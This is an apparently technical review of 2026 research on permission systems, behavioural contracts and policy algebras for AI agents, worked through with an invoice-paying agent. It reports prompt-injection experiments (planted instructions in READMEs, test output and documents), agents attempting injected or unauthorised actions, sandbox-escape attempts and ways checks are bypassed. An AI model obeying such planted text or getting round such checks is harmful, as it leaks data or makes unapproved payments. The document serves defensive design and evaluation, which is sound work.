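*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a permission system for coding agents that defines a capability as a pair, `Cap[e, φ]`. Here `e` is an effect type (reading a file, writing one or executing a command), and `φ` is a test that takes a call's arguments and returns true or false. A capability covers a proposed call if the tool has that effect type and the arguments pass the test. The program that runs the agent stores the capabilities outside the model's context and refuses any call that none of them covers.

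Suppose a coding agent has this capability:

`Cap[Read, path is inside src/]`

A request to read `src/parser.py` passes. A request to read `src/../.env` also starts with `src/`, but `..` means "go up one directory", so the file is outside `src/`. CapScope works out the file's real location, following any symbolic links, before it applies the test. It therefore refuses the second request, which a simple text comparison would have allowed.

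CapScope has no effect type for payments, but the definition extends to one easily:

`Cap[Pay, payee is registered and amount <= 2000 EUR]`

This is the invoice agent's attribute-based rule in CapScope's notation, and it produces the same decisions. As with file paths, the checker must determine what the arguments refer to. For example, the number 1,800 could be in pounds. A supplier number is used to look up a bank account, and if that account changes between the check and the transfer, the payment made will differ from the one approved. The payment tool should therefore use the same account details that the decision point checked.

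One capability is no broader than another if both have the same effect type and every set of arguments that passes the first one's test also passes the second's. The contract's payment clause fits inside the per-agent policy because every amount up to €2,000 is also within the €5,000 limit. A program can verify this if both tests use simple comparisons, but not in general if they are arbitrary code. Bouras and colleagues store their tests as path prefixes and lists of allowed commands for this reason. Permitting only simple comparisons makes a contract notation less flexible, but it lets the security team compare a contract with the policy before the agent runs.

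CapScope separates permission requests from the ceiling that limits them. At the start of a session, a language model sees the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and proposes the permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and fixes it as the ceiling for the session. When an agent later hands a subtask to another agent, it requests permissions for that agent, and the host grants those within the ceiling. The host drops an excessive request entirely instead of trimming it. Under a €5,000 ceiling, a request for payments up to €8,000 would produce no payment permission, whereas an intersection of the two would produce a limit of €5,000.

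If a necessary call is outside the ceiling, the host can ask the user to approve one more capability, but the model can't approve its own request.

### How CapScope performed

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test suite. Four agents shared each repair: an orchestrator, a runner that ran the tests, a patcher that edited the code and a verifier that ran the tests again. The researchers planted an instruction in one of five places, such as the project's README, a code comment or the test output. It told the agents to run a project utility or write to a project file. Either action could be legitimate maintenance in another task, but the repair didn't need it. The researchers tested each combination of project and location three times under each of four permission schemes, for a total of 300 runs, all with the model qwen3.5-flash.

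| Permission scheme | Injected action executed | Repairs completed | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of prohibitions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One list of permissions per task, shared by all four agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The prohibitions had almost no effect, because they listed familiar dangers such as `sudo` and the injected actions were ordinary. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, so the protection came mostly from the check and much less from the model not proposing the action.

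In the three runs where the attack succeeded, the agent had the permission the attack required. Bouras and colleagues say this can happen when a grant is wider than the subtask requires, or when the injected text influences how the orchestrator describes the subtask and therefore which permissions the next agent receives.

CapScope also caused some false denials. In two of its seven failed repairs, the ceiling lacked a write permission that the patcher needed. In two others, the runner proposed the correct edit but wasn't allowed to make it, and the edit never reached the patcher. The last three passed the tests but ran out of time. Agents often tried again after being refused, which probably accounts for part of the extra time.

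Five small repairs and one model are too few to predict a success rate for finance agents, but the gap between the last two rows suggests a weakness in the invoice agent's contract. The shared list failed in 33 runs because whichever agent read the planted text also had the permissions meant for the others. The invoice agent both reads suppliers' documents and makes payments, so its contract is closer to the shared list than to CapScope. To get closer to CapScope's result, the company would have to split the agent into a reader without payment permission and a payer that never sees the documents. Even then, the payer would depend on figures the reader took from those documents.

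CapScope also doesn't keep data confidential. An agent that is allowed to read one file and write another can copy the first into the second, and an allowed test command can run whatever code the project contains.

### The parts of a behavioural contract

Many published contracts cover more than permissions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts design by contract, a practice in which programmers write down what a component needs and what it guarantees. The adapted contract has six parts, illustrated below with the invoice agent.

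| Part | What it tests | Example | Can it serve as an authorisation rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The state before the agent starts | The supplier register is available | Only for the decision to start a run |
| Hard invariants | Every state during the run | Today's payments total at most €12,000 | If the checker can work out the next state in advance |
| Soft invariants | Every state, with temporary breaches tolerated | Emails keep a professional tone | No |
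| Hard governance constraints | Every action | No payment exceeds €2,000 | Yes |
| Soft governance constraints | Every action, with temporary breaches tolerated | The agent stays within its usual number of tokens | No |
| Recovery | Nothing: it lists corrective steps after a soft breach | Ask the model to rewrite the email | No |

A hard governance constraint has nearly the same form as a CapScope test. It evaluates one action and returns true or false, so an enforcement point can apply it before the action happens.

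Hard invariants describe states, which a monitor ordinarily observes only after they exist. For the daily total, the checker can enforce the limit in advance by adding the requested amount to what the agent has already paid and refusing the request if the sum exceeds €12,000. Bhardwaj's own example, that the agent reveals no personally identifiable information, is harder to enforce because something has to recognise such information in a message before the agent sends it.

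The soft parts tolerate breaches by design. Bhardwaj's central definition uses a probability `p`, a tolerance `δ` and a recovery window of `k` steps. An agent satisfies its contract if both of these statements hold:

- With probability at least `p`, every hard constraint holds at every step.
- With probability at least `p`, whenever the share of soft constraints satisfied falls below `1 - δ`, it returns to at least `1 - δ` within `k` steps.

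This definition suits rules about tone, because a curt email followed by a polite one does little harm. But if a developer classes the €2,000 limit as soft, with a window of three steps, the agent could pay €9,000 by mistake and then make an ordinary payment of €500. Because the second payment is within the limit, the breach counts as repaired under the definition, even though the €9,000 has not been recovered.

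Bhardwaj's own arithmetic shows the same problem. An agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent steps has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing without a breach. If recovery works 95% of the time, the chance that every breach is repaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%. The 95% figure is the relevant one for tone, but the 37% figure is still the relevant one for payments, because recovery doesn't make a breach less likely.

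The definition requires even hard constraints to hold only with probability `p`. Bhardwaj suggests a `p` of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses, so an agent could break a hard constraint in one session out of 100 and still satisfy its contract. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) distinguishes these probabilistic contracts from rules that a checker applies at the point where the model's output becomes a tool call, blocking violations before execution. A company can take the hard governance constraints out of a behavioural contract and have a checker apply them instead. Enforcing those constraints then no longer depends on how likely the model is to obey, at least for calls that reach the checker.

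Each part also needs different information. The amount and the payee are in the call, but a rule such as "tone score at least 0.7" needs another program, usually another model, to produce the score. Bhardwaj leaves that program to whoever deploys the contract.

### What Bhardwaj's experiment measured

The abstract of Bhardwaj's paper reports 200 scenarios, 7 models, 1,980 sessions and hard-constraint compliance of 88–100%. These figures come from two separate tests.

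Each of the 200 scenarios was an invented record of five to eight steps, with the violations already marked and no live model involved. The checking software found every violation. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this shows only that the software applies its own rules consistently. If a record contains the entry "personal data detected: true", finding the violation is easy because the person who wrote the record has already done the difficult work of detecting personal data.

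The 1,980 sessions were conversations with live models about personal finance. In the main comparison, seven models each held 30 conversations with a contract and 30 without. Under a contract, the model's prompt included the rules, a monitor checked each turn, and the software prompted the model to correct soft violations, whereas models without a contract were given no rules. GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven, was also the judge and scored every response, including its own, against 12 constraints.

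Hard compliance ranged from 88.2% to 100% with the contract and from 83.8% to 100% without it. Only two of the seven models improved by a statistically significant amount. The percentages are average shares of constraints satisfied, so a high percentage can accompany many breaches. Mistral Large 3 scored 88.2% with a contract and averaged 4.23 hard violations per six-turn conversation.

Nothing in the procedure blocked those violations. Bhardwaj writes that the software logged hard violations without attempting recovery, and that only soft ones led to a new prompt. He describes the monitor checking, scoring, notifying and attempting soft recovery at each turn, but he describes no step that withholds an action. In one hypothesis for a separate test with adversarial prompts, he assumes that the monitor blocks non-compliant actions before they reach the user, which doesn't match this procedure.

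The 88–100% therefore measures how well models followed rules they had read, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, not the share of forbidden payments a contract would stop. A working enforcement point would stop every payment over €2,000 that passed through it, even if the model had ignored its instructions. The experiment also provides little evidence about tool use, since the agents were giving advice, and Bhardwaj lists agents that call tools among the cases that still need testing.

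Bhardwaj's main positive finding is doubtful too. Models with a contract averaged 6.15 soft violations per conversation, against 0.10 for models without one. He argues that the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. But he also says that the same evaluator checked both groups against the same constraints. If so, it should have detected violations in the second group too, so either the contract made the models behave worse or the two evaluations differed in some way he doesn't report.

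A later test removed parts of the contract to see what each contributed. For each of four models, the average number of soft violations was identical to two decimal places in all three versions that kept the soft constraints. This is also odd, because Bhardwaj says he ran separate conversations for each version, and separate conversations would rarely agree so exactly.

Bhardwaj, the sole author, withheld implementation details and several formulas because a patent was pending, which made the work harder to check. A follow-up, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), states the formulas in full and reports that the patent claim has been withdrawn. Its main experiment addresses a different question but is relevant to promises about conduct. When two copies of one model worked in sequence, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. A company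 that uses a second copy of the invoice agent's model to review the agent's emails shouldn't count on it to catch the agent's mistakes.

When Bhardwaj put the contract's rules in the prompt, words such as "prohibited" triggered the cloud provider's default content filter. The filter blocked 40–60% of legitimate conversations until Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive setting and softened the wording. This problem doesn't arise if only a decision point reads the contract.

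### Turning a design document into rules

In *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*, deVadoss (2026) proposes the broadest of these contracts, the Agent Capability Contract, as a record of why an agent should exist. Its 14 fields include the business owner and funding, the agent's purpose and "non-purpose", permitted tools and their scopes, data classes, memory, model choice, triggers for human approval, test evidence, and rules for versions and retirement. He calls it a design artifact rather than a governance artifact, and expects separate controls to enforce it.

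Some of the contract's fields translate almost directly into checks. Tool scopes, rate limits and write permissions become operations, budgets and argument limits. Others, such as the agent's level of autonomy, need interpretation first. The levels run from L0, where the agent only observes, to L4, where it carries out high-impact work. At L2 the agent prepares actions and a person approves them, so an L2 invoice agent would need the clerk's approval for every payment. At L3 it may execute reversible or low-risk actions by itself, but somebody has to decide whether a €2,000 payment is low-risk before a decision point can enforce that level.

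DeVadoss reports results from a mathematical model in which his architecture completed 70.6% of 10,000 tasks safely, compared with 45.2% for a single broad agent. Removing least-privilege tool scopes raised policy violations from 23.9 to 43.0 per 1,000 tasks. The model's formula for violations assumes that stronger least privilege makes them less likely, so this increase follows from the assumption and is not evidence that least privilege works.

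The "non-purpose" field is the hardest to enforce as written. Suppose it forbids the invoice agent from negotiating prices with suppliers. No simple test on an email's arguments can detect negotiation, and a model that judges the text will sometimes be wrong. The company can enforce the field more reliably by restricting what the agent's tools can do. Song gives a constructed example of an agent that checks product reviews before publication. Its contract forbids changing a customer's text, and the gateway lets it only publish the review or send it to a person, so the agent cannot edit it.

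The invoice agent's email tool could similarly accept only an invoice number and a choice of prepared messages, such as a request for a missing purchase-order number, and fill in the rest itself. The agent could then no longer negotiate, whatever its model produced. It also couldn't answer a supplier's unusual question, so a clerk would have to.

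## How do the organisation's policy and the contract together decide a request?

In Bonatti and colleagues' algebra, a policy is the set of requests it permits. Call the organisation policy's set `O`, the per-agent policy's set `A` and the contract's set `C`. The agent's effective permissions are the requests that belong to all three:

`effective permissions = O ∩ A ∩ C`

The decision point tests the request against each layer's rules and permits it only if every layer permits it, so it doesn't need to list any of these sets.

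### Four requests

| Request | Organisation policy | Per-agent policy | Contract | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €1,800 to a registered supplier | Yes, under €10,000 | Yes, under €5,000 | Yes, under €2,000 | Passes |
| Pay €3,000 to a registered supplier | Yes | Yes | No, over €2,000 | Fails |
| Email a registered supplier | No, outside the company | Yes, no rule of its own | Yes | Fails |
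| Read payroll records | Yes, as finance records | Yes, no rule of its own | No, not listed | Fails |

For payments, the calculation takes the lowest of the three limits, €2,000, and keeps the contract's condition that the payee is a registered supplier. The other two layers don't restrict payees.

Suppose the organisation's policy permits email only within the company, and the contract permits email only to suppliers. If no address is on both lists, the agent can't email anybody, even though the policy and the contract each permit some email.

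The three failures need different remedies. The developer can get the €3,000 payment through by raising the contract's limit, although raising it beyond €5,000 would have no further effect. No change to the contract will allow the email. The payroll request is the worrying one, because the developer could allow it by adding one line to the contract. The policy and the contract provide two checks only where both restrict something, and only the contract restricts access to payroll data.

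The per-agent policy's "yes, no rule of its own" also depends on how the company treats omissions. The security team wrote this policy only to lower the payment limit. If it contained only a permission to pay up to €5,000, and the decision point applied default deny within each layer, the policy would permit no reading, and the intersection would stop the agent from opening an invoice. A layer meant only to lower one limit therefore has to permit everything else. In the contract, however, leaving out payroll has to count as a refusal. The company has to decide what an omission means in each layer before it can combine them.

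### Combining policies in MAPL

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, present MAPL, a policy language for agents in which intersection is the only way to combine policies. A MAPL policy has three parts:

- `R`, the patterns of resources and operations it allows, such as all finance data;
- `D`, the patterns it denies;
- `C`, its constraints, which include limits on arguments and required attestations (signed statements that an earlier step has finished).

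A request passes if it matches `R`, doesn't match `D` and satisfies everything in `C`. To combine two policies, the enforcement point works part by part:

```
R' = R1 ∩ R2
D' = D1 ∪ D2
C' = MostRestrictive(C1, C2)
```

`MostRestrictive` takes the smaller of two numeric limits, keeps only the patterns that both policies allow, and accumulates all the required attestations and denied patterns. The organisation policy and the contract would combine like this:

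| Part | Organisation policy | Contract | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Finance records, payments, email | Invoices, purchase orders, payments, email | Invoices, purchase orders, payments, email |
| Denied | Email outside the company | Nothing | Email outside the company |
| Constraints | Payments up to €10,000 | Payments up to €2,000; payees and email recipients are registered suppliers | Payments up to €2,000; payees and email recipients are registered suppliers |

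The combined rules still list email as an allowed operation, even though no email can satisfy both the constraint and the denial. Someone who reads only the allowed patterns would misunderstand what the agent can do.

Denials accumulate, so one denial in any layer overrides every permission. This rule is called deny-overrides. MAPL allows no exceptions to it and uses temporary groups to handle emergencies instead.

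Policies form a chain. A department's policy lists the company's base policy as its parent, and a team's policy lists the department's. In Rajagopalan and Rao's example, the base policy requires that the user has logged in, and the finance policy adds a stronger login check. Resources can have policies too. A database's policy might reject any query that contains `DROP` or `DELETE`, whoever sends it. The enforcement point allows a request only if both the caller's side and the resource's side allow it, so a resource's policy can only take access away, whereas in AWS it can also grant access.

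Attestations let a policy depend on the order of events. In another of their examples, the email tool works only after a reporting tool has finished, and the reporting tool works only after an analysis has finished. The invoice agent's payment tool could require an attestation from the purchasing system that the invoice matches an order, just as its macaroon could require a discharge.

Combining the policies takes very little time. Rajagopalan and Rao report less than 100 microseconds for a typical chain of three to five policies.

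They are less convincing when they argue that a hierarchy needs only roughly `log M + N` policies, rather than a separate rule for every pairing of `M` users with `N` resources. The logarithm gives the number of levels in a hierarchy, not the number of policies in it. A company with 1,000 agents in teams of ten, and ten teams to a department, has three levels of policy above each agent. But it has 100 teams, ten departments and one head office, so it could need 111 policies, plus another 1,000 if each agent has its own contract. That is still far fewer than a rule for every pairing, but the total grows in proportion to the number of agents.

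### Why an added policy can only narrow permissions

Bonatti and colleagues' algebra already guarantees that no contract can take an agent beyond the organisation policy. A similar argument shows that a company can add layers without checking whether a new one accidentally grants something:

1. Let `E` be the agent's effective permissions before the addition, and `N` the requests that the new policy permits. Afterwards, the effective permissions are `E ∩ N`.
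2. Take any request in `E ∩ N`. By the definition of an intersection, it is also in `E`.
3. So every request that passes after the addition would have passed before it.
4. The same argument applies to the next policy, and the one after that.

Suppose a request passes the combination of MAPL policies 1 and 2. To show that it also passes policy 1 alone, one has to check each part of that policy. The request matches the patterns that both policies allow, so it matches policy 1's allowed patterns. It matches neither policy's denials, so policy 1 doesn't deny it. One also has to show that it satisfies policy 1's constraints, but Rajagopalan and Rao's proof sketch leaves out this step.

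The missing step is easy for the payment limit, because an amount that is at most the smaller of €10,000 and €2,000 is also at most €10,000. The step also holds for required attestations, because a request that has all of them has the ones policy 1 requires.

Taking the smaller number fails when a limit sets a minimum. Suppose the organisation policy requires at least two approvers for a payment and the contract requires at least one. The smaller number is one, so adding the contract weakens the organisation policy. For minimums, the rule has to take the larger number. Rajagopalan and Rao were probably thinking only of maximums, but an implementer who follows the published rule literally could lose the guarantee.

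The proof covers adding a policy but not editing one, and an edit can widen permissions. For example, if the developer raises the contract's payment limit from €2,000 to €4,000, the agent's effective limit also rises to €4,000. Removing a policy is the reverse of adding one, so it can only widen permissions or leave them unchanged.

### An agent without a contract

In MAPL, an absent policy contributes no constraints, so if somebody deploys the invoice agent without its contract, the agent can do whatever the two remaining layers permit. It can pay up to €5,000 to any payee, registered or not, and read payroll records. If the per-agent policy is missing as well, the payment limit rises to €10,000. Only the email to a supplier still fails.

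The rule treats a missing policy as permitting every request rather than none. This is reasonable for optional layers, because many teams will never write a policy of their own, and treating each missing policy as a refusal would stop all their agents.

Under default deny, a forgotten line in a capability contract causes a failure that people notice. But if the developer forgets the whole contract, the agent works without any failures, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. Misspelling the agent's name in the contract could have the same effect, if the decision point then finds no contract for the agent.

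An expired contract would cause a worse problem. If the decision point discards expired contracts and treats a missing contract as no constraint, the invoice agent's payment limit rises from €2,000 to €5,000 the day after its contract ends.

AWS normally refuses a request when an identity-based policy is missing, but it skips a missing boundary or session policy. A company that writes its contracts as session policies therefore has the same problem as with MAPL, which it could mostly avoid by writing them as identity-based policies.

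The remedy is to make the contract a required layer:

```
if there is no approved, unexpired contract for this agent:
    deny
otherwise:
    permit only if O, A and C all permit the request
```

A company could probably do this within MAPL. Its base policy could require an attestation, signed by the deployment system, that the agent's contract has been loaded. Required attestations accumulate, so no department or team could remove this one.

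Even when a contract is required, a developer in a hurry could write one that allows everything, and the agent could again do whatever the other layers permit. But a reviewer would at least have a file they could reject.

### MAPL's 174 test cases

Rajagopalan and Rao tested their system on 174 cases and report that it blocked every attack without a false positive. The cases cover 18 variants of 11 attack patterns, such as prompt injection, data exfiltration and denial of service, with each variant repeated on average nearly ten times across agent frameworks and configurations. The repetition helps test the adapters that connect the system to each framework, but it doesn't make the attacks more varied.

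Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose system the tests evaluate. Independent testers might have chosen attacks that the policies did not anticipate. In one test, modelled on a reported attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser, a document contained hidden instructions to leak credentials. The policies in that test already denied access to credential files and restricted connections to outside addresses. With those policies in place, the system only had to run the check to block the attack, and the test confirms that it did.

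The false-positive result is hard to interpret because the evaluation doesn't give the number of legitimate requests. The result applies to the fixed part of the check. The system can run additional checks, some of which use a language model to judge a request, and Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that these could block legitimate work if an administrator configures them badly.

### Permissions with usage limits

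The intersection doesn't record earlier payments, so it can't enforce the contract's daily budget by itself. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language in which each permission has a quota of uses, which is one by default.

Agenra checks each call against two lists of permissions, one for the user and one that serves as a ceiling for the application. The invoice agent has no individual user behind it, so its two lists could hold the organisation's rules and the contract. A call goes through these steps:

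1. The checker works out the call's effects from the tool's declaration. A message to two recipients has two effects, even if both addresses are the same.
2. For each effect, it goes down one list in order, picks the earliest permission that matches and has quota left, and reserves one use.
3. It does the same on the other list.
4. If every effect has a permission on both lists, it deducts the reserved uses and then lets the tool run. Otherwise it cancels all the reservations and refuses the call.

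A call that passes the check but then fails in the tool still uses up quota. This makes sense for payments, because a payment that returns an error may still have gone through.

Suppose the organisation's list permits ten payments in a task and the contract permits six. Each payment reduces both counters. The seventh payment fails because the contract's counter has reached zero, although the organisation's counter still has four left. The organisation and the contract's writer can each set a quota without knowing the other's.

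Agenra's quotas count uses, not euros. A quota of six payments of at most €2,000 each keeps spending within the contract's €12,000 budget, but it also blocks a seventh payment when the first six were for €50 each. A policy may also declare the application's list to be the same as the user's, as Shivakumar and colleagues do in their main example. The two sets of counters remain separate, but a mistake in one list is also in the other.

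Some values aren't known when somebody writes the policy. An Agenra policy can leave a gap for an address and specify the only lookup that may fill it. For the invoice agent, the lookup could fetch the supplier's bank account from the supplier register. If someone emails to say that the account has changed, that email can't fill the gap. If a later lookup returns a different account, the gap becomes invalid for the rest of the task and the agent can't use it to make a payment.

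### What changes once permissions run out

The proof about added policies no longer holds for single requests when policies include usage counters. For example, suppose the organisation's list permits one payment in total, to any supplier, and the agent proposes to pay supplier A and then supplier B. Under this list alone, the payment to A passes and the payment to B fails. If the agent also has a contract that permits only payments to B, the payment to A fails and uses no quota, so the payment to B passes.

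A weaker guarantee still holds: the organisation's list alone would have permitted the sequence containing only the calls that passed both lists, because refused calls leave the counters unchanged. For example, the contract can change which supplier gets the one payment, but it can't allow a second one.

Widening a permission can also stop an agent from doing its work. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example about deleting two objects, which works equally well with payments. A list contains these permissions, in this order:

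1. One payment to supplier B.
2. One payment to supplier A.

At first, the agent can pay supplier A and then supplier B. Somebody then widens permission 1 to cover either supplier. The payment to A now uses permission 1, because it is the earliest match. That leaves permission 2, which doesn't cover B, so the agent can no longer pay A and then B, although it can pay A twice.

A better rule for choosing which permission to use up wouldn't always help. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent's first payment is to A. A later payment to B will fail if the checker uses up the first permission, and a later payment to C will fail if it uses up the second. The checker has to choose before the next payment is requested. Barth and Mitchell found this problem in licences for digital media in 2006, as Shivakumar and colleagues point out.

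Agenra can check an edited policy for such losses before anyone uses it. It tries to prove that every sequence of calls that worked under the old policy still works under the new one. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test this. The checks approved all 21 that preserved every sequence and none of the 30 that did not. The checks also approved a real change from the app builder Dyad, which had raised a quota of free messages from five to ten.

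Approval of a change means the agent can still do its work, but the change may still be unsafe. For example, raising the quota for sending a report from one to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second send, which the task was supposed to rule out.

### What Agenra's verified core proves

The part of Agenra that decides on calls is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs about its programs. The paper proves that both lists cover every effect of a permitted call and that no counter exceeds its quota. Lean checks selected parts of this argument, including the choice of permissions, on the same code that runs when an agent makes a call. This rules out a common weakness of such proofs, where the proof describes a simplified model that differs slightly from the real program.

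The proofs assume that the program handles one call at a time, and a lock enforces this. Twenty simultaneous payment requests therefore can't all pass a check against the same outdated total.

Several other parts must work correctly but have not been proved to do so. Ordinary Python code translates the policy for the Lean core and passes the approved call to the tool. The tools must have only the effects that their declarations list. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it really had, the checker allowed an undeclared deletion. A mistake in the declaration of the invoice agent's payment tool could similarly hide a payment from both lists.

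They also tried an earlier version with live models, which had to deliver a report while planted text told them to send confidential material.

| Model | Unauthorised sends without a guard | Unauthorised sends with Agenra | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20, with or without a guard |
| Hermes | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20, with or without a guard |

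A simpler guard, handwritten for this task, also reduced unauthorised sends to zero, so the trial doesn't show an advantage for Agenra's design. Without an attack, both models completed all five of their tasks under every arrangement, so the attacks still disrupted the work even when the guard prevented unauthorised sends.

### A cascade of security profiles

Each of the layers so far has its own list of permissions. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, add a security profile to each layer, with four levels: Low, Medium, High and Very High. A higher profile brings stricter requirements, such as human approval for more kinds of action and more detailed logs. The profile that applies to a request comes from a cascade:

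`effective profile = platform ⊔ team ⊔ user ⊔ agent ⊔ publication`

The last term is the profile that reviewers approved when the company published the agent as a service for others to call. The symbol `⊔`, called a join, selects the higher of two profiles. If the agent's profile is High and all the others are Medium or Low, the result is High. A developer can tighten the platform's settings this way but can't loosen them.

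In mathematics, the join of two things is the lowest point in an ordering that is at least as high as both. Tripathi and colleagues order policies by strictness, so a higher policy has fewer permissions and more obligations. The join of two sets of tools is therefore their intersection, which can be confusing because joining two lists of permissions sounds as if it should produce a longer list.

They combine the rest of a policy in the same direction. For the invoice agent, with invented values, it could look like this:

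| Part of the policy | How two layers combine | Organisation | Contract | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | The stricter one | Medium | High | High |
| Tools | Only those in both | Read, pay, export | Read, pay, email | Read, pay |
| Running costs per task | The smaller budget | €5 | €3 | €3 |
| Human approval | Required if either layer requires it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Log entries | All that either layer requires | Agent, amount | Amount, invoice number | Agent, amount, invoice number |

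The full version also combines the data the agent may hold in memory and its rules for saving work before the budget runs out.

Tripathi and colleagues prove that their combination is the least restrictive policy that respects both layers. This rules out a system that refuses every request, which would also satisfy the proof that added policies only narrow permissions. For sets, the result holds because any set of requests that stays within both `O` and `C` is contained in `O ∩ C`, so no acceptable set can be larger than the intersection. Combining the layers therefore adds no restrictions of its own, and if the invoice agent can't do something it needs to do, at least one layer forbids it.

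A profile never grants access. Moving the agent from Medium to High doesn't entitle it to more data, because each tool call must also pass separate checks on roles, the agent's list of tools, data classes, budget and approval.

But the profiles are rather coarse. In the scheme's settings, Medium requires approval for destructive actions, while High requires it for all writes and all effects outside the system. A developer who chooses High to get detailed logs would also need a clerk to approve every payment, even one for €20. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that real organisations may need profiles that can't be ranked on one scale, such as one for privacy and another for safety.

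### What the 94.8% measures

Tripathi and colleagues compared their system with a simpler one that checks only roles and lists of allowed tools. The workload had 1,936 proposed actions in 612 runs, and 842 of the actions violated a policy.

| Measure | Roles and tool lists | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Violating actions met with an intervention | 565 of 842 (67.1%) | 798 of 842 (94.8%) |
| Acceptable actions met with an intervention | 23 of 1,094 (2.1%) | 46 of 1,094 (4.2%) |
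| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time per decision | 38 ms | 71 ms |

An intervention is any decision except allowing the action to proceed. The 798 interventions were 619 refusals, 121 requests for human approval and 58 redirections, in which the system made the agent save its work before spending more. Refusals alone amount to 73.5% of the violations. The protection provided by the 121 approval requests depends on what the approvers would have decided, which the evaluation doesn't cover.

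The researchers assembled the workload from conformance tests, adversarial cases and what they call production-like traces. They describe these categories but don't explain how they produced or labelled the individual actions, and in the evaluation they don't name a language model that proposed them. Readers therefore can't tell from the workload how often a real agent would attempt a violation, or which kinds it would attempt most.

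It is also unclear what a score below 100% means for a system like this. A violating action is by definition one that breaks at least one of the system's own rules, so a correct check with correct information would catch all of them. Tripathi and colleagues explain the gap by separating two sources of error:

`P(violation gets through) ≤ P(wrong facts) + P(violation gets through, given correct facts)`

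Their algebra addresses only the last term. They attribute the 44 misses to wrong facts, such as a document with the wrong label, an incomplete description of a tool or an out-of-date record of a service. The system did worst on attempts to escape a sandbox or reach the network. It intervened in 34 of 43 such cases and missed the rest mainly because it had classified commands incompletely. Similarly, if a clerk has wrongly marked a fraudster as a registered supplier, all three of the invoice agent's layers will allow a payment to him.

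If this explanation is right, the 94.8% depends largely on how many wrong labels the workload contained. A company could get a higher figure with a better-kept supplier register, or a much lower one with a neglected register.

The comparison with the simpler system has a similar limitation. Many of the violations concerned data labels, budgets or approvals, which a system of roles and tool lists doesn't check. The 27.7-point difference shows that adding those checks catches more of these violations, but the comparison doesn't test intersection against another way of combining the same checks.

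The drop in completed tasks, from 90.7% to 86.9%, is probably the more useful result for a company considering such a scheme, since it suggests that the extra checks prevent some tasks from being completed, even on a workload that their designers wrote. If the percentages refer to the 612 runs, the stricter system completed about 23 fewer of them.

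## Which rule wins when the layers disagree?

To intersect the layers, a decision point needs to know only whether each one permits the request. But one rule set may have no rule about the request, and another may fail to produce an answer. Intersection is also only one way to settle a disagreement. The company chooses a combining algorithm, which reduces several verdicts to one, and that choice determines whether the invoice agent can email its suppliers.

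### Four verdicts and four algorithms

Any rule set can use XACML's four verdicts: permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate (an error). For the supplier email, the contract returns "permit", the organisation policy returns "deny", and the per-agent policy returns "not applicable" because it contains only a payment limit. The common algorithms for combining verdicts produce different decisions from these three.

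| Algorithm | How it decides | Email to a registered supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | One denial defeats any number of permissions | Refused |
| Permit-overrides | One permission defeats any number of denials | Sent |
| First-applicable, organisation policy listed first | The first rule that covers the request decides | Refused |
| First-applicable, contract listed first | The first rule that covers the request decides | Sent |
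| Most-specific | The rule with the narrowest scope decides | Sent |

Nobody changed a rule between these rows. Under first-applicable, whoever puts the rules in order settles the matter, possibly without noticing.

The most-specific algorithm favours the developer, because a contract covers only one agent and its rules are nearly always narrower than the organisation's. Here, the ban covers all agents and all outside addresses, while the contract's clause covers one agent and a short list of suppliers. Sometimes the algorithm gives no answer, because each rule is narrower in a different respect. If the organisation forbids every agent to write to one particular supplier during a lawsuit, that rule is narrower about the recipient, but the contract's rule is narrower about the agent.

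### Why deny-overrides is not intersection

Deny-overrides and intersection both block the email, but they differ on payroll. The organisation policy permits agents to read finance records, which include payroll, and the other two layers have no rule about it. Deny-overrides lets the agent read everyone's salary because one layer permits it and none denies it. Intersection blocks the request because the contract must also permit it and doesn't.

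Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer (2026), in *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies*, describe the effect of each algorithm with simple set operations, which make the difference easy to see. Under deny-overrides with a default denial, a rule set allows whatever its permissions cover minus whatever its denials cover. Let `P1` and `D1` be the requests that the security team's rules permit and deny, and `P2` and `D2` the same for the developer's rules. The company can pool all the rules and apply deny-overrides once, or it can evaluate each author's rules separately and intersect the results:

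```
pooled:       (P1 ∪ P2) − (D1 ∪ D2)
intersected:  (P1 ∩ P2) − (D1 ∪ D2)
```

Denials have the same effect in a pool and an intersection. Either author can grant a permission alone in a pool, but an intersection requires both to grant it. To get the effect of an intersection from a single list, a company has to replace the permissions with every combination of one from each author, so 20 permissions from one and 30 from the other could become 600.

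Adding a default denial at the end of the contract fixes the payroll problem. The contract then returns "deny" for payroll instead of "not applicable", so deny-overrides also rejects the request.

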